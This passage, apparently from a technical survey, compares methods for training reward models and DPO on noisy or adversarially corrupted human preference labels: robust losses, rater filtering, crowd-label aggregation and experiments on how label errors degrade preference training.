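Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the DPO version of label smoothing, conservative DPO, to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell. Its formula replaces the minus sign in the corrected loss with a plus and drops the division, which reverses the effect on the gap. In the same example, the flips cut the fitted gap from 2.2 to 1.0. Smoothing with e = 0.2 shrinks it further, to 0.6, while the corrected loss restores it to 2.2. Smoothing protects against overconfidence in individual labels, but the fitted gap then understates how strongly raters prefer one answer.

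Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, treat the two methods as settings of one dial. With a smoothing rate r, training gives a weight of 1 − r/2 to the recorded label and r/2 to the reversed one. Negative values of r are allowed, and the corrected loss is the case r = −2e / (1 − 2e). If the best rate on clean data would be r*, the best rate under random flips is

r = (r* − 2e) / (1 − 2e)

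If r* is 0.2, the best smoothing rate is 0.11 at 5% noise, zero at 10% and −0.33 at 20%. In Wei and colleagues' classification experiments, the best rate also went from positive to negative as noise rose. They also report that training works better when it starts with the ordinary loss and switches to a negative rate later, because neural networks tend to learn the easy, clean examples first. A developer who adds smoothing because the labels are very noisy may therefore be changing the rate in the wrong direction.

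### Treating wrong labels as outliers

If errors are few but not random, a single noise rate describes them badly. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead give every comparison its own offset δ:

P(recorded winner wins) = sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ)

A large offset can explain away any label, so their method, R³M, adds a penalty of λ × |δ| to the loss. This is an L1 penalty, one proportional to the absolute size of the offset, and it leaves many offsets at exactly zero. For a given reward model, the best offset is

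δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r(winner) − r(loser)), 0)

With λ = 0.3, the logarithm is 0.85. If the model scores the recorded winner 3 points higher, δ is zero and the label keeps its usual training weight of 0.05. If the model scores the recorded winner 3 points lower, δ is 3.85 and the label's weight is 0.3 instead of 0.95. A suspect label still affects training, but no label's weight can exceed λ.

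This cap can correct for random flips without knowing the noise rate. With λ = 0.3, the fitted gap in the running example is 2.1, close to the clean 2.2. However, on clean data where 90% of honest raters choose A, the same λ gives a gap of 3.4, because the method treats the honest 10% partly as outliers and exaggerates the majority's preference. The right λ depends on how much of the disagreement is error, so choosing it requires much the same information as estimating the noise rate.

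Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward error is at most a constant times (s + d) / n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, d is the number of prompt-answer pairs to score, and n is the number of comparisons. This bound goes to zero only if s grows more slowly than n. A workforce that always gets 5% of labels wrong doesn't meet this condition, because s then grows in proportion to n.

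The theorem also doesn't show that the offsets help, only that sparse errors do limited harm to ordinary maximum likelihood training. It sets λ to 1/n and averages the rest of the loss over n comparisons. Raising an offset by one unit then adds 1/n to the penalty and lowers the average loss by less than 1/n, so every offset stays at zero and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The evidence for using offsets comes from experiments where some offsets were positive. In the human preference data Bukharin and colleagues used, R³M gave positive offsets to 1.2% of dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of summarization comparisons, and judgments from the language model Claude 3 matched those labels less often than the rest.

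### Trimming is filtering during training

A developer can go further and reduce the weight of the worst-fitting labels to zero. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) does this with trimmed maximum likelihood, which jointly chooses a reward model and a share 1 − ε of the comparisons to maximize the likelihood of the chosen labels. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.05, it drops 500. A simple way to search for the subset is to fit the model, set aside the 500 comparisons with the highest loss, refit on the rest, and repeat.

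Trimming high-loss labels during training is label-level filtering based on the partly trained model's predictions. Unlike a filter applied before training, it can restore a label in a later round if the model's predictions come to match it. But like other filters that rely on a reward model, it can discard correct labels. If ten raters split nine to one, trimming 10% removes the dissenter's label, even though the dissenter may be the only one who checked the facts. Down-weighting high-loss labels partly removes them, so much of what papers present as tolerance is filtering without a list of removed labels.

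### When the chance of a flip depends on the pair

Correcting with a single noise rate also fails if errors cluster in hard material. Suppose half the labels are for casual chat, where none are flipped, and half are for code, where 40% are flipped, for an average of 20%. Correcting everything at 20% overcorrects chat, where a true 90% preference pushes the model toward an impossible probability of 1.17. It also undercorrects code, giving an estimate of only 63% when the true preference is 90%.

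Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability ε for each pair. A logistic regression predicts it from the answers' lengths, how probable the language model finds them, and the rewards the model gives them. If p is the model's probability that the recorded winner is really better, the loss is

−log((1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p))

This corrects the model's prediction to match noisy labels, without changing the labels. The term inside the logarithm is the probability of seeing the recorded label after a possible flip. The label has no effect on training when ε is 0.5, and above 0.5 training moves the model toward the answer the rater rejected.

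The next table compares how strongly one label pushes the model toward the recorded winner under each method. The noise rate or flip probability is 0.2, and R³M's λ is 0.3.

| Loss | Model scores recorded winner 3 higher | Equal scores | Model scores recorded winner 3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Smoothed | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Corrected | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| R³M | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
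| Trimmed, if the last label is among those dropped | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Xu and colleagues' loss | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Robust DPO gives a surprising label more influence than plain DPO does. It also gives correct labels more influence, and it relies on them outnumbering the wrong ones on similar pairs. This works when labels are flipped at random, but it would help someone who deliberately mislabeled a few chosen pairs.

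Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the same model as clean data would, provided the flip probabilities are accurate. They also prove that training finds the flip model's parameters quickly, provided the language model already predicts true preferences, so each proof assumes the other's result. In practice, they first fit the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training, then alternate between updating the two models. The likelihood alone does not determine p and ε, because replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves it unchanged. The Dawid-Skene model has the same ambiguity.

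### Arbitrary labels and the breakdown point

Robust statistics often makes no assumptions about the bad data. Under arbitrary contamination, an adversary who knows the method and has seen the honest data can replace a share of it with anything. A method's breakdown point is the share of bad data above which its error can become arbitrarily large. Suppose five raters score an answer 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. If the first rater changes their score to a million, the mean rises to about 200,000, but the median rises only from 7 to 8. The breakdown point is zero for the mean and one half for the median.

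A vote between two answers cannot be an extreme value, so the danger from bad raters is that the wrong answer wins. If honest raters choose A with probability p, and a share γ of raters always vote for B, A keeps its majority on average only while p × (1 − γ) is above one half. The limit is 44% hostile raters at p = 0.9, 33% at 0.75, and 17% at 0.6. If the votes are the only evidence, changing the loss function cannot recover the right answer for a pair beyond its limit, because honest raters who preferred B could have produced the same votes. Staying under the limit across a whole dataset does not protect every part of it, since attackers who supply a small share of all labels can be a majority on one topic.

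*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies the best way to combine yes-or-no reports when k of n experts are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone's reports and collude. The honest experts' errors may be correlated in any way. If the share of adversaries is low enough, the rule that minimizes the worst-case average error is a truncated mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. For example, if seven of ten experts vote yes and k = 2, the rule keeps five yes votes and one no, so the estimate is 83% instead of the 70% a plain average would give.

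For experts who are 75% accurate on both kinds of question, with yes and no equally likely, Guo and Kong's conditions allow up to one third adversaries, the same limit as above. They measure harm by regret, the extra error compared with someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth. Regret is 0.25 with no adversaries, 0.28 with 10%, 0.33 with 20% and 0.50 at one third, which is no better than a coin flip. Beyond that limit, the best rule is to ignore the experts. Using the rule also requires knowing k, and regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in k. When Guo and Kong combined 100 image classifiers, simple majority voting did nearly as well as their best rules, because most of the classifiers were right most of the time.

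### When most raters are dishonest

When most of the data is dishonest, no method can guarantee the right answer from the data alone. If half of a dataset centers on 3 and the other half has the same shape but centers on 8, either half could be the fake one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) instead gives a method that returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Bad data that looks like the honest data can shift an estimate only a little, and bad data that looks different forms a separate cluster with its own entry on the list. If a share α of the data is honest, the length of the list depends on 1/α, not on the size of the dataset.

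The developer can then use a few verified data points to pick the right entry from the list. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and is often far smaller than the number needed to learn the answer from verified data alone. The resulting estimate can still be rough. When only a minority fraction α of the data is honest, with spread σ, Charikar and colleagues estimate the honest data's average to within about σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10% honest data, that bound is about three times the spread, and it does not shrink as the dataset grows. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods could produce only low-accuracy lists, so even the best entry was a poor estimate.

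*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies this approach to raters. Each rater scores a random selection of items. A share α of raters are reliable, and the rest may collude with full knowledge of what the reliable ones do. The project manager also rates a few items. The method seeks the best share β of the items and returns a set of that size whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set.

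The method works because reliable raters roughly agree on which items are good. In a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, their rows would be nearly identical if every cell were full. Two raters seldom rate the same item, so comparing them directly is useless. The algorithm instead fills in the whole table at once, under a constraint that favors tables built from a few repeated patterns. At most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one, and the manager's ratings show which of them to believe.

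The manager cannot skip this step. If only a third of raters are reliable, the others could form two groups that each copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings but apply it to shuffled items. All three groups would then be equally consistent, so the manager could not tell from the ratings alone which group is reliable.

The manager must supply about log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) ratings, times an unknown constant, regardless of the number of raters or items. If 40% of raters are reliable, and the manager wants the best half of the items with an error of at most 0.1, the formula gives roughly 800. The formula for each rater, 1/(βα³ε⁴), gives over 300,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think their requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, but as it stands the theorem shows what is possible, not how many ratings to collect in practice. The guarantee also concerns average quality, so the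 selections on a small topic could all be wrong while the set as a whole stays within the allowed error.

*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives a similar result for learning threshold functions, which are rules that output yes above some cutoff. Most workers can be adversarial, as long as the others err at random with a bounded probability and the developer has some verified data.

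| Method | Errors its guarantee covers | What the developer must know or have | Uses rater identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss, including robust DPO | Random flips at one rate below one half | The noise rate | No |
| R³M | Sparse errors, whose share shrinks as the data grows | A suitable λ | No |
| Xu and colleagues' loss | Random flips whose probability varies by pair | Accurate flip probabilities | No |
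| Truncated mean | Any reports from a limited minority | The number of adversaries, and several reports per item | No |
| Steinhardt and colleagues' method | Any ratings, even from a majority | The reliable share and some trusted ratings | Yes |

### What it costs to ignore rater identity

Most of these methods treat labels as if they all came from one imperfect rater, which ignores useful information unless every rater is equally unreliable. By Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate, 1,000 labels with a 20% noise rate are as useful as about 360 clean ones, regardless of which raters made the errors. Suppose 600 of the labels come from faultless raters and 400 from people clicking at random. The noise rate is still 20%, but a developer who could identify the random clickers could exclude their labels and keep 600 clean ones. If the errors instead come from 200 labels by people who always pick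 the worse answer, excluding those labels leaves 800 clean ones, and reversing them gives 1,000.

Filtering also loses some useful data. The earlier 20-question test with a pass mark of 13 catches 87% of clickers but fails 10% of honest raters, and it uses 5% of the judgments if each rater gives 400 answers. If the developer applies the test after the work is done and discards everything from raters who fail, filtering beats keeping everyone and using the corrected loss only when more than about 17% of raters are clickers. When 10% are clickers, keeping everyone is equivalent to having about 7% more data, and when 40% are, filtering is equivalent to having about 30% more. If the developer instead tests applicants first and replaces those who fail, filtering is better once clickers exceed 3% or 4% of applicants, assuming those who pass keep working as carefully as they did during the test.

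## Tests on crowdsourced data with known answers

The guarantees in the last two sections depend on how raters really make mistakes. Researchers can check this on crowdsourced datasets with known answers. They hide the answers, combine the raters' labels with each method, and count how many items each method gets right.

### Removing spammers or discounting them

Raykar and Yu compared majority voting, EM and SpEM, their own algorithm for removing spammers, on four datasets of this kind.

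| Task | Items | Labels per item | Raters SpEM dropped | Majority vote | EM | SpEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two blue bird species apart | 108 | 39 | 11 of 39 | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 800 | 10 | 12 of 164 | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Which of two events came first? | 462 | 10 | 3 of 76 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Is a headline positive or negative? | 100 | 10 | 1 of 38 | 80% | 86% | 86% |

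On the bird photos, SpEM dropped more than a quarter of the 39 raters and beat majority voting by 15 points. EM kept all of them and beat it by 14. On the other three tasks, SpEM and EM tied. EM gives a spammer's votes almost no weight, so dropping the spammer changes little. The practical benefit of removal is that the developer can stop paying that person.

Even the six-point gain on headlines may not have needed a rater model. Raykar and Yu also measured how often each method scores a random positive headline above a random negative one, and voting beat SpEM, 94% to 90%. The share of positive votes ranked the headlines well, but one half was the wrong cutoff for calling a headline positive, and a few gold questions could have helped choose a better one.

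In simulations with five good raters and up to 100 random clickers, SpEM found almost 90% of the clickers, while a cutoff on EM's estimates found about 40%. SpEM's labels were clearly better than EM's only when clickers made up more than about 70% of the workforce. With more items per rater, EM did about as well as SpEM. When only a few raters labeled each item, neither method did much better than majority voting. When one of the two answers was rare, majority voting did best, because the other methods had too few examples to estimate how well each rater recognized the rare answer.

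The spammer score also flagged someone who was hardly a spammer. In a dataset without known answers, 33 volunteers labeled Irish economic news as positive, negative or irrelevant. One volunteer received a low score, but according to the organizers he had debated the meaning of the question at length and changed his labeling strategy at least once.

### Filtering by reputation

SpEM relies on the Dawid-Skene model of how raters err. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) designed a filter to also catch raters who don't fit any such model. Their algorithm uses only items on which raters disagree. The raters on each side of a disagreement split a penalty of 1 equally. If four raters call a document relevant and one calls it irrelevant, the four get 0.25 each and the dissenter gets 1. A rater's "soft"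 penalty is their average penalty over all the disputed items they labeled.

The "hard" version assigns each side's whole penalty to one rater, spreading the penalties as evenly as possible by minimizing the sum of d(d + 1)/2 over all raters, where d is the number of penalties a rater receives. It then adds up each rater's penalties instead of averaging them. Raters who label many items and often give answers that few others gave tend to get the highest hard penalties, because few other raters can be assigned those penalties instead. With either version, the developer removes the rater with the highest penalty, recalculates, and repeats.

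Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if every rater is honest and has a fixed accuracy, more accurate raters get lower soft penalties on average. The soft penalty also separates honest raters from raters who answer yes to everything, provided honest raters are a large enough majority. That majority must be larger when most true answers are yes, because raters who always say yes are then usually right.

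Colluding raters can defeat the soft penalty. Suppose each item has three honest labels, all correct, and four colluders give the wrong answer every time. Each honest rater gets a penalty of 1/3 and each colluder only 1/4, so the filter removes the honest raters first. For an aggregation rule based on the hard penalty, Jagabathula and colleagues prove a limit on how many items colluders can corrupt, as long as each item has at least one correct honest label. They also show that if every item has r honest labels, k colluding accounts can make the true answers to roughly k/(2r) items impossible to recover by any method, unless the developer knows something about who the raters are. Traganitis and Giannakis point out that penalty methods like this one also assume that most raters are honest.

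The next table gives the results of hard-penalty filtering on five real datasets. The numbers in parentheses are how many raters the researchers removed.

| Task | Raters | Labels per item | Vote | Vote after filtering | EM | EM after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 164 | 10 | 91.9% | 92.5% (3) | 93.0% | 93.3% (5) |
| Which of two events came first? | 76 | 10 | 93.9% | 94.4% (5) | 94.1% | 94.1% (0) |
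| Is a document relevant? (small set) | 68 | 2.9 | 74.3% | 80.5% (2) | 70.2% | 81.2% (6) |
| Is a document relevant? (large set) | 386 | 5.5 | 64.2% | 67.8% (10) | 67.0% | 68.6% (9) |
| Is a tweet positive? | 66 | 5.0 | 69.6% | 73.3% (1) | 71.2% | 71.7% (1) |

Filtering made little difference with ten labels per item but helped more with three to five. On the tweets, removing one rater raised the vote's accuracy by 3.7 points. On the small relevance set, EM did worse than voting until the filter removed six raters, so a filter can improve a rater model as well as replace it.

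These results are best cases, because Jagabathula and colleagues tried removing one to ten raters and reported whichever number gave the highest accuracy, which requires the true answers. Hard-penalty filtering matched or improved the unfiltered result in about 70% of their trials and made the labels worse in the rest. The largest gain was on the small relevance set, but about 83% of its documents were relevant, so marking all of them relevant would have beaten both filtered results.

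Some of the removed raters gave nearly every item the same label, and others gave labels unrelated to the truth. Four of those removed had rated tweets and were accurate on one kind of tweet but not the other. The researchers suggest these four may have had a different view of what counts as positive. In a simulation where about 30 of 100 raters were bad, the researchers removed ten raters at a time. When the bad raters clicked at random, 89% to 94% of those removed were either bad raters or honest ones with below-average accuracy, compared with 70% to 77% when the bad raters always said yes.

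### Where a simple vote is hard to beat

Later rater models add terms for item difficulty, each rater's areas of expertise, or the amount of evidence about each rater. These terms often help little or not at all. The table covers 14 methods on the two yes-or-no tasks and 10 on the two tasks with four possible answers.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best method | Worst method |
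|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two product listings the same item? | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| How relevant is a document? | 4.9 | 54.2% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 45.3% |
| How adult is a website's content? | 8.4 | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model comes within half a point of the best method on every task. On the website task, no method beats voting by more than half a point. On document relevance, two methods that describe each rater with a single quality score do worse than voting. Their accuracy falls once items have more than about four labels, which can happen when a method gives the wrong raters more weight.

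A full confusion matrix is useful when raters' accuracy depends on the true answer, as in the product task. Raters easily notice a difference between two listings, but they must check every feature to confirm a match. A single accuracy number per rater cannot express this. Overall accuracy partly hides the benefit of the matrix, because 88% of the pairs are different products, so a method that never reported a match would score 88%. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches found, rises from 59% with voting to 72% with Dawid-Skene.

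Weighting raters by estimated quality can also be less accurate than treating them equally. When people scored the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, the plain average of ten scores was off by 12.0 points. Three weighting methods were off by 12.2, 13.9 and 16.4.

Gold questions added little when each item had many labels. The tweets about companies had 20 labels each, and using a 20-question entry test to set Dawid-Skene's starting estimates changed its score from 96.0% to 95.9%. With only three labels per item, simulated tests helped most methods slightly.

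### Training through the noise

All of these scores measure the labels, but a developer wants a good model, and a model can average out some label errors as it trains. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labeled examples to sets of correctly labeled images. For handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each correct one. Some random labels are right by chance, so at that level about 11 labels in 101 name the true digit and about 10 name each of the nine others. A small network trained on this data still recognized 91% of digits.

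Networks also tolerated random labels on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, a larger network trained with ten random labels for every correct one reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has far more categories, a network trained with five random labels for every correct one had the right answer among its top five predictions 70% of the time.

These experiments favor keeping everything, because the random labels were added to the correct ones. In a paid workforce, each label from a clicker uses money that could have bought an honest one. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% on digits when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or about 23 times. The theory of random flips predicts a similar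 increase of about 21 times, or (51/11)², because the number of labels needed grows with the square of the ratio of all labels to informative ones.

Tolerance also fails when one wrong answer becomes as common as the right one. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by concentrating the errors on particular wrong digits. Accuracy held up while the correct label remained slightly more common than the leading wrong one, then fell sharply near the point where the two were equally common. The errors could depend on the true category but not on the individual image, and the study explicitly excluded adversaries. The network and its settings mattered too. With 100 random labels per correct one, the simplest model, a perceptron, got only about 40% of digits right, and noisier data called for lower learning rates.

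### One label for many items, or several for few

If a model can average over errors, a developer might do better to label each item once and cover more items. But raters can't then be compared with each other, and ordinary EM estimates that every rater is perfect. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, instead compared each rater with the model. Their method trains a model on the raw labels, uses its predictions as provisional true answers to estimate each rater's confusion matrix, retrains the model with labels weighted accordingly, and repeats the cycle.

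Suppose the partly trained model is right on 90% of two-choice items, and its errors are independent of the rater's. An honest rater who is 75% accurate agrees with it 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of the time, while a rater who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time. After 100 labels each, the two are easy to tell apart. This comparison requires rater IDs and a model that has not memorized the labels, since a model that reproduces every label agrees with every rater.

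In the retraining step, a label from a rater with accuracy p contributes

p × L + (1 − p) × L′

if the two answers are equally common and the rater errs equally often on both. As before, L is the loss on the label as given and L′ the loss on the reversed label. This is label smoothing with a separate rate for each rater. Khetan and colleagues report that it works much better than the corrected loss, whose weights become unstable when raters are close to guessing. A clicker's label counts equally for both answers, but with the logarithmic loss used for preferences it would not drop out entirely. It would pull the gap between the two scores toward zero.

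Khetan and colleagues tested their method on three image datasets, using simulated raters for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and real crowdsourced labels for MS-COCO. When the number of labels was fixed and new items cost nothing, labeling as many items as possible, once each, gave the best models. In their theory, this holds only if raters' accuracy exceeds a threshold.

A rough calculation shows why accuracy matters. By Chowdhury and colleagues' result for random flips, a label with error rate e is worth about (1 − 2e)² clean labels. The table below extends this reasoning to repeated labels and gives the value, in clean labels, of three labels used in different ways. The last column gives the cost of preparing a new item, as a multiple of the cost of one label, above which collecting three labels per item is better than collecting one.

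| Rater accuracy | Three items, one label each | One item, three labels used separately | One item, majority of three | Item cost above which repeating wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 4.1 |

If new items are free, coverage does better than overlap in every row. The advantage is large with good raters but almost disappears with poor ones, so with poor raters any other benefit of overlap, such as identifying raters who click at random, can make overlap the better choice.

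*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied the same choice nine years earlier and was more favorable to repetition. It reports that when preparing an item costs anything, even labeling every item several times can bring a considerable advantage. Relabeling only the items whose current answers are most uncertain generally works better still. The two papers differ mostly in what they take an item to cost. Khetan and colleagues add that the earlier studies of repeated labeling did not use a trained model's predictions to help estimate the true labels, which makes single labels look worse than they need to.

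A developer who collects several labels per item must also decide whether to merge them before training. In the table, training on the three labels separately works better than training on their majority when raters are 60% or 75% accurate, and worse when they are 90% accurate. The two approaches are about equal at 80%. The majority of three poor raters is often wrong, and merging hides the disagreement that would have shown this. Merging works better with more labels. With raters at 75%, the two approaches are about equal at five labels per item, and merging is better at seven. Ibrahim and colleagues find that methods that train directly on all the raters' labels often outperform methods that merge them first, possibly because the direct methods also use the content of the items. Merging is simpler and takes less computation.

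### What does not carry over to preference data

Most preference comparisons have only one label, which rules out voting, Dawid-Skene, and reputation filtering, since reputation filtering penalizes raters only for disagreeing with each other. Khetan and colleagues' approach could in principle work if the developer kept rater IDs and used a reward model as the judge. But if the reward model is right on only 70% of pairs, the honest rater in the earlier example agrees with it 60% of the time instead of 70%, and telling that rater from a clicker takes about four times as many labels. Like other filters, the method could also penalize minority tastes as errors.

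Without true answers, the developer also cannot try removing one to ten raters and keep whichever number works best. The 70% success rate is a better guide than the accuracies in the table to how reputation filtering would perform in practice, but even that rate comes from tasks with largely factual answers.

The image experiments overstate how much label noise a preference dataset can tolerate. With ten digits, nearly 90% of labels can be wrong while the correct digit is still the most common label, because the errors are spread over the nine other digits. A preference comparison has only one wrong answer, so the limit is 50%.

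If the developer shuffles the order of the two answers, each position should win about half the time, so the rare-answer problem that hurt EM and SpEM mostly goes away. A language model can also produce new pairs of answers easily, which favors coverage over overlap unless good prompts are hard to get.

A split vote also means something different in preference data. When 39 people label a photo of a bird, the dissenters are wrong, and a method that discards their votes improves the label. In a preference comparison, a split may correctly show that one answer is only slightly better, and merging the votes into one winner loses that information.

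## Experiments on preference training

Most preferences have no right answer to check against, unlike labels for bird photos or handwritten digits. Researchers who study preference training therefore either corrupt labels on purpose or clean a real dataset and test whether the trained model gives better answers. Another model usually judges these answers, which limits what the results can show.

### How fast performance falls

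Gao and colleagues worked on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task, they trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labeled each pair by the reward model's scores, with one of three kinds of error:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
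- Stochastic noise draws the winner using the Bradley-Terry formula, so nearly equal answers often get the wrong label and clearly unequal ones rarely do.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing them, which also affects close pairs most.

The win rate is how often the DPO-trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's. When the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%. The three kinds of noise did about the same damage at equal noise rates.

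The theory of random flips predicts a curve of this shape. Chowdhury and colleagues' result implies that raising the noise rate from 10% to 20% divides the number of clean labels a dataset is equivalent to by 1.8, while raising it from 30% to 40% divides it by 4. Gao and colleagues draw on published estimates to put the noise rate of real preference data at 20% to 40%, about where the curve steepens. However, those estimates count any disagreement with an expert or other reference as error. The language model also had only 770 million parameters, so the exact losses may not hold for current systems.

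Two standard ways of making training more cautious did not help. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model had little effect and sometimes lowered the win rate. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered it considerably.

Filtering helped against two of the three kinds of noise, stochastic and Gaussian. For each pair, the researchers computed the probability that the better answer would win, and dropped the pair if this was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removes every pair whose scores differ by less than 1.4. In the summarization task with 20% stochastic noise, the chance that a pair is mislabeled is 44% for a gap of 0.2, 3% for a gap of 3, and at most 18% for any pair that passes this filter. The 0.8 threshold discarded over half the data and still improved the win rate at every level of stochastic and Gaussian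 noise. A threshold of 0.99 discarded too much and made the results worse.

The filter measures the gap in reward between two answers, not whether the recorded label is right, so when labels are flipped at random, it just discards data. This is also a best case for the filter, because the gaps came from the same reward model that was used to define the correct labels and evaluate the result, and a developer with such a model could correct every label instead of filtering.

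### What accuracy does not show

Developers often check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether this check would reveal bad labels. Raters often fail to notice when someone swaps the answer they chose, so Wu swapped labels in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which crowd workers picked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Its training set has 160,800 comparisons. The table gives results for the smaller of Wu's two reward models (86 million parameters).

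| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked the opposite way from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

At 10%, accuracy barely changes, although the model has reordered one test pair in nine. The two figures imply that about 6 pairs in 100 went from right to wrong and about 5 from wrong to right. Some of this reordering would probably also occur between two clean training runs, since small differences can tip close pairs either way.

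Wu puts more emphasis on the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the winning and losing answers. It fell by half with 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model, and with 33% swapped in a model of 2 billion parameters. A halved margin is expected from the arithmetic of random flips. If honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, the gap in a model that fits the labels perfectly halves at a noise rate of 19%. If they prefer A 60% of the time, it halves at 25%. The reordered pairs are better evidence of harm, because halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, and a developer can compensate by halving the penalty for drifting from the original model.

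Wu tested which answers reward models select when some of their training labels are swapped. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored that selection. The gain over a random answer shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. Yet each corrupted model's own score for its selection kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress even from a model trained on random labels. The model trained with 50% of labels swapped partly rewarded length, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between an answer's length and its score.

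These swaps added to errors already in the dataset, which Wu estimates at 10% to 15%. Counting both, the margin halved at a total noise rate of roughly 23% to 26% for the smaller model and 36% to 38% for the larger one. Statistical tests could detect even the 10% swap, but they required several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers seldom have either.

The choice of pairs to corrupt also mattered. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that training gives the most weight to flipped labels on clear pairs, and the paper does not resolve the question.

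The result seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that noise on close pairs is no worse than random noise. But their stochastic noise leaves even a close pair more likely to be labeled correctly than not, so on average the labels still favor the right answer. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, so more data of that kind would only reinforce the reversed preference.

### When errors follow a pattern

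Raters who lack a skill also make systematic errors. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, simulated such raters by having a small language model supervise a larger one. The small model wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which the larger model learns to copy examples. A second version of the small model then chose one answer from each pair the larger model produced.

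Fine-tuning on the flawed examples still produced a model better than its supervisor. DPO on the flawed comparisons then brought little or no improvement on math problems, database queries and safe instruction-following, and sometimes made the model worse. DPO improved the model on the math task when the researchers replaced the small judge with one that always identified the better answer. With the unreliable judge, only a strong penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model prevented a decline, but that penalty also stopped the model from unlearning errors it had copied from the examples.

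The math task also gives a rough comparison of filtering with robust losses. After one round of DPO on all the comparisons, the model solved 32% of the problems. Keeping only the 15% of comparisons on which the small judge was most confident raised this to 36%. The researchers also tried several alternative losses, apparently on comparisons that had passed this filter:

| Method | Solved after round 1 | Solved after round 4 |
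|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between answers | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

The filter made a difference of four points, while changing the loss never made a difference of more than about one. Robust DPO did slightly worse than plain DPO in every round. This fits the theory, since robust DPO gives surprising labels extra influence, which amplifies the mistake if the judge misreads a whole class of problems. Smoothing, which weakens all labels, lost the least here. Still, these are small differences on one task, and DPO improved the fine-tuned model so little that the filter seems mainly to have prevented damage.

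Iterative label refinement did better by using the comparisons to improve the example answers instead of training the model on them directly. Ye and colleagues split the examples into two halves, trained a model on each, and had each model write new answers for the half it had not seen. A new answer could replace the old one if the judge preferred it, with at most 15% of examples replaced per round. They then trained a fresh model on the improved examples. A wrong comparison can spoil one example, but it cannot keep pushing the model further in a bad direction, as it can with DPO.

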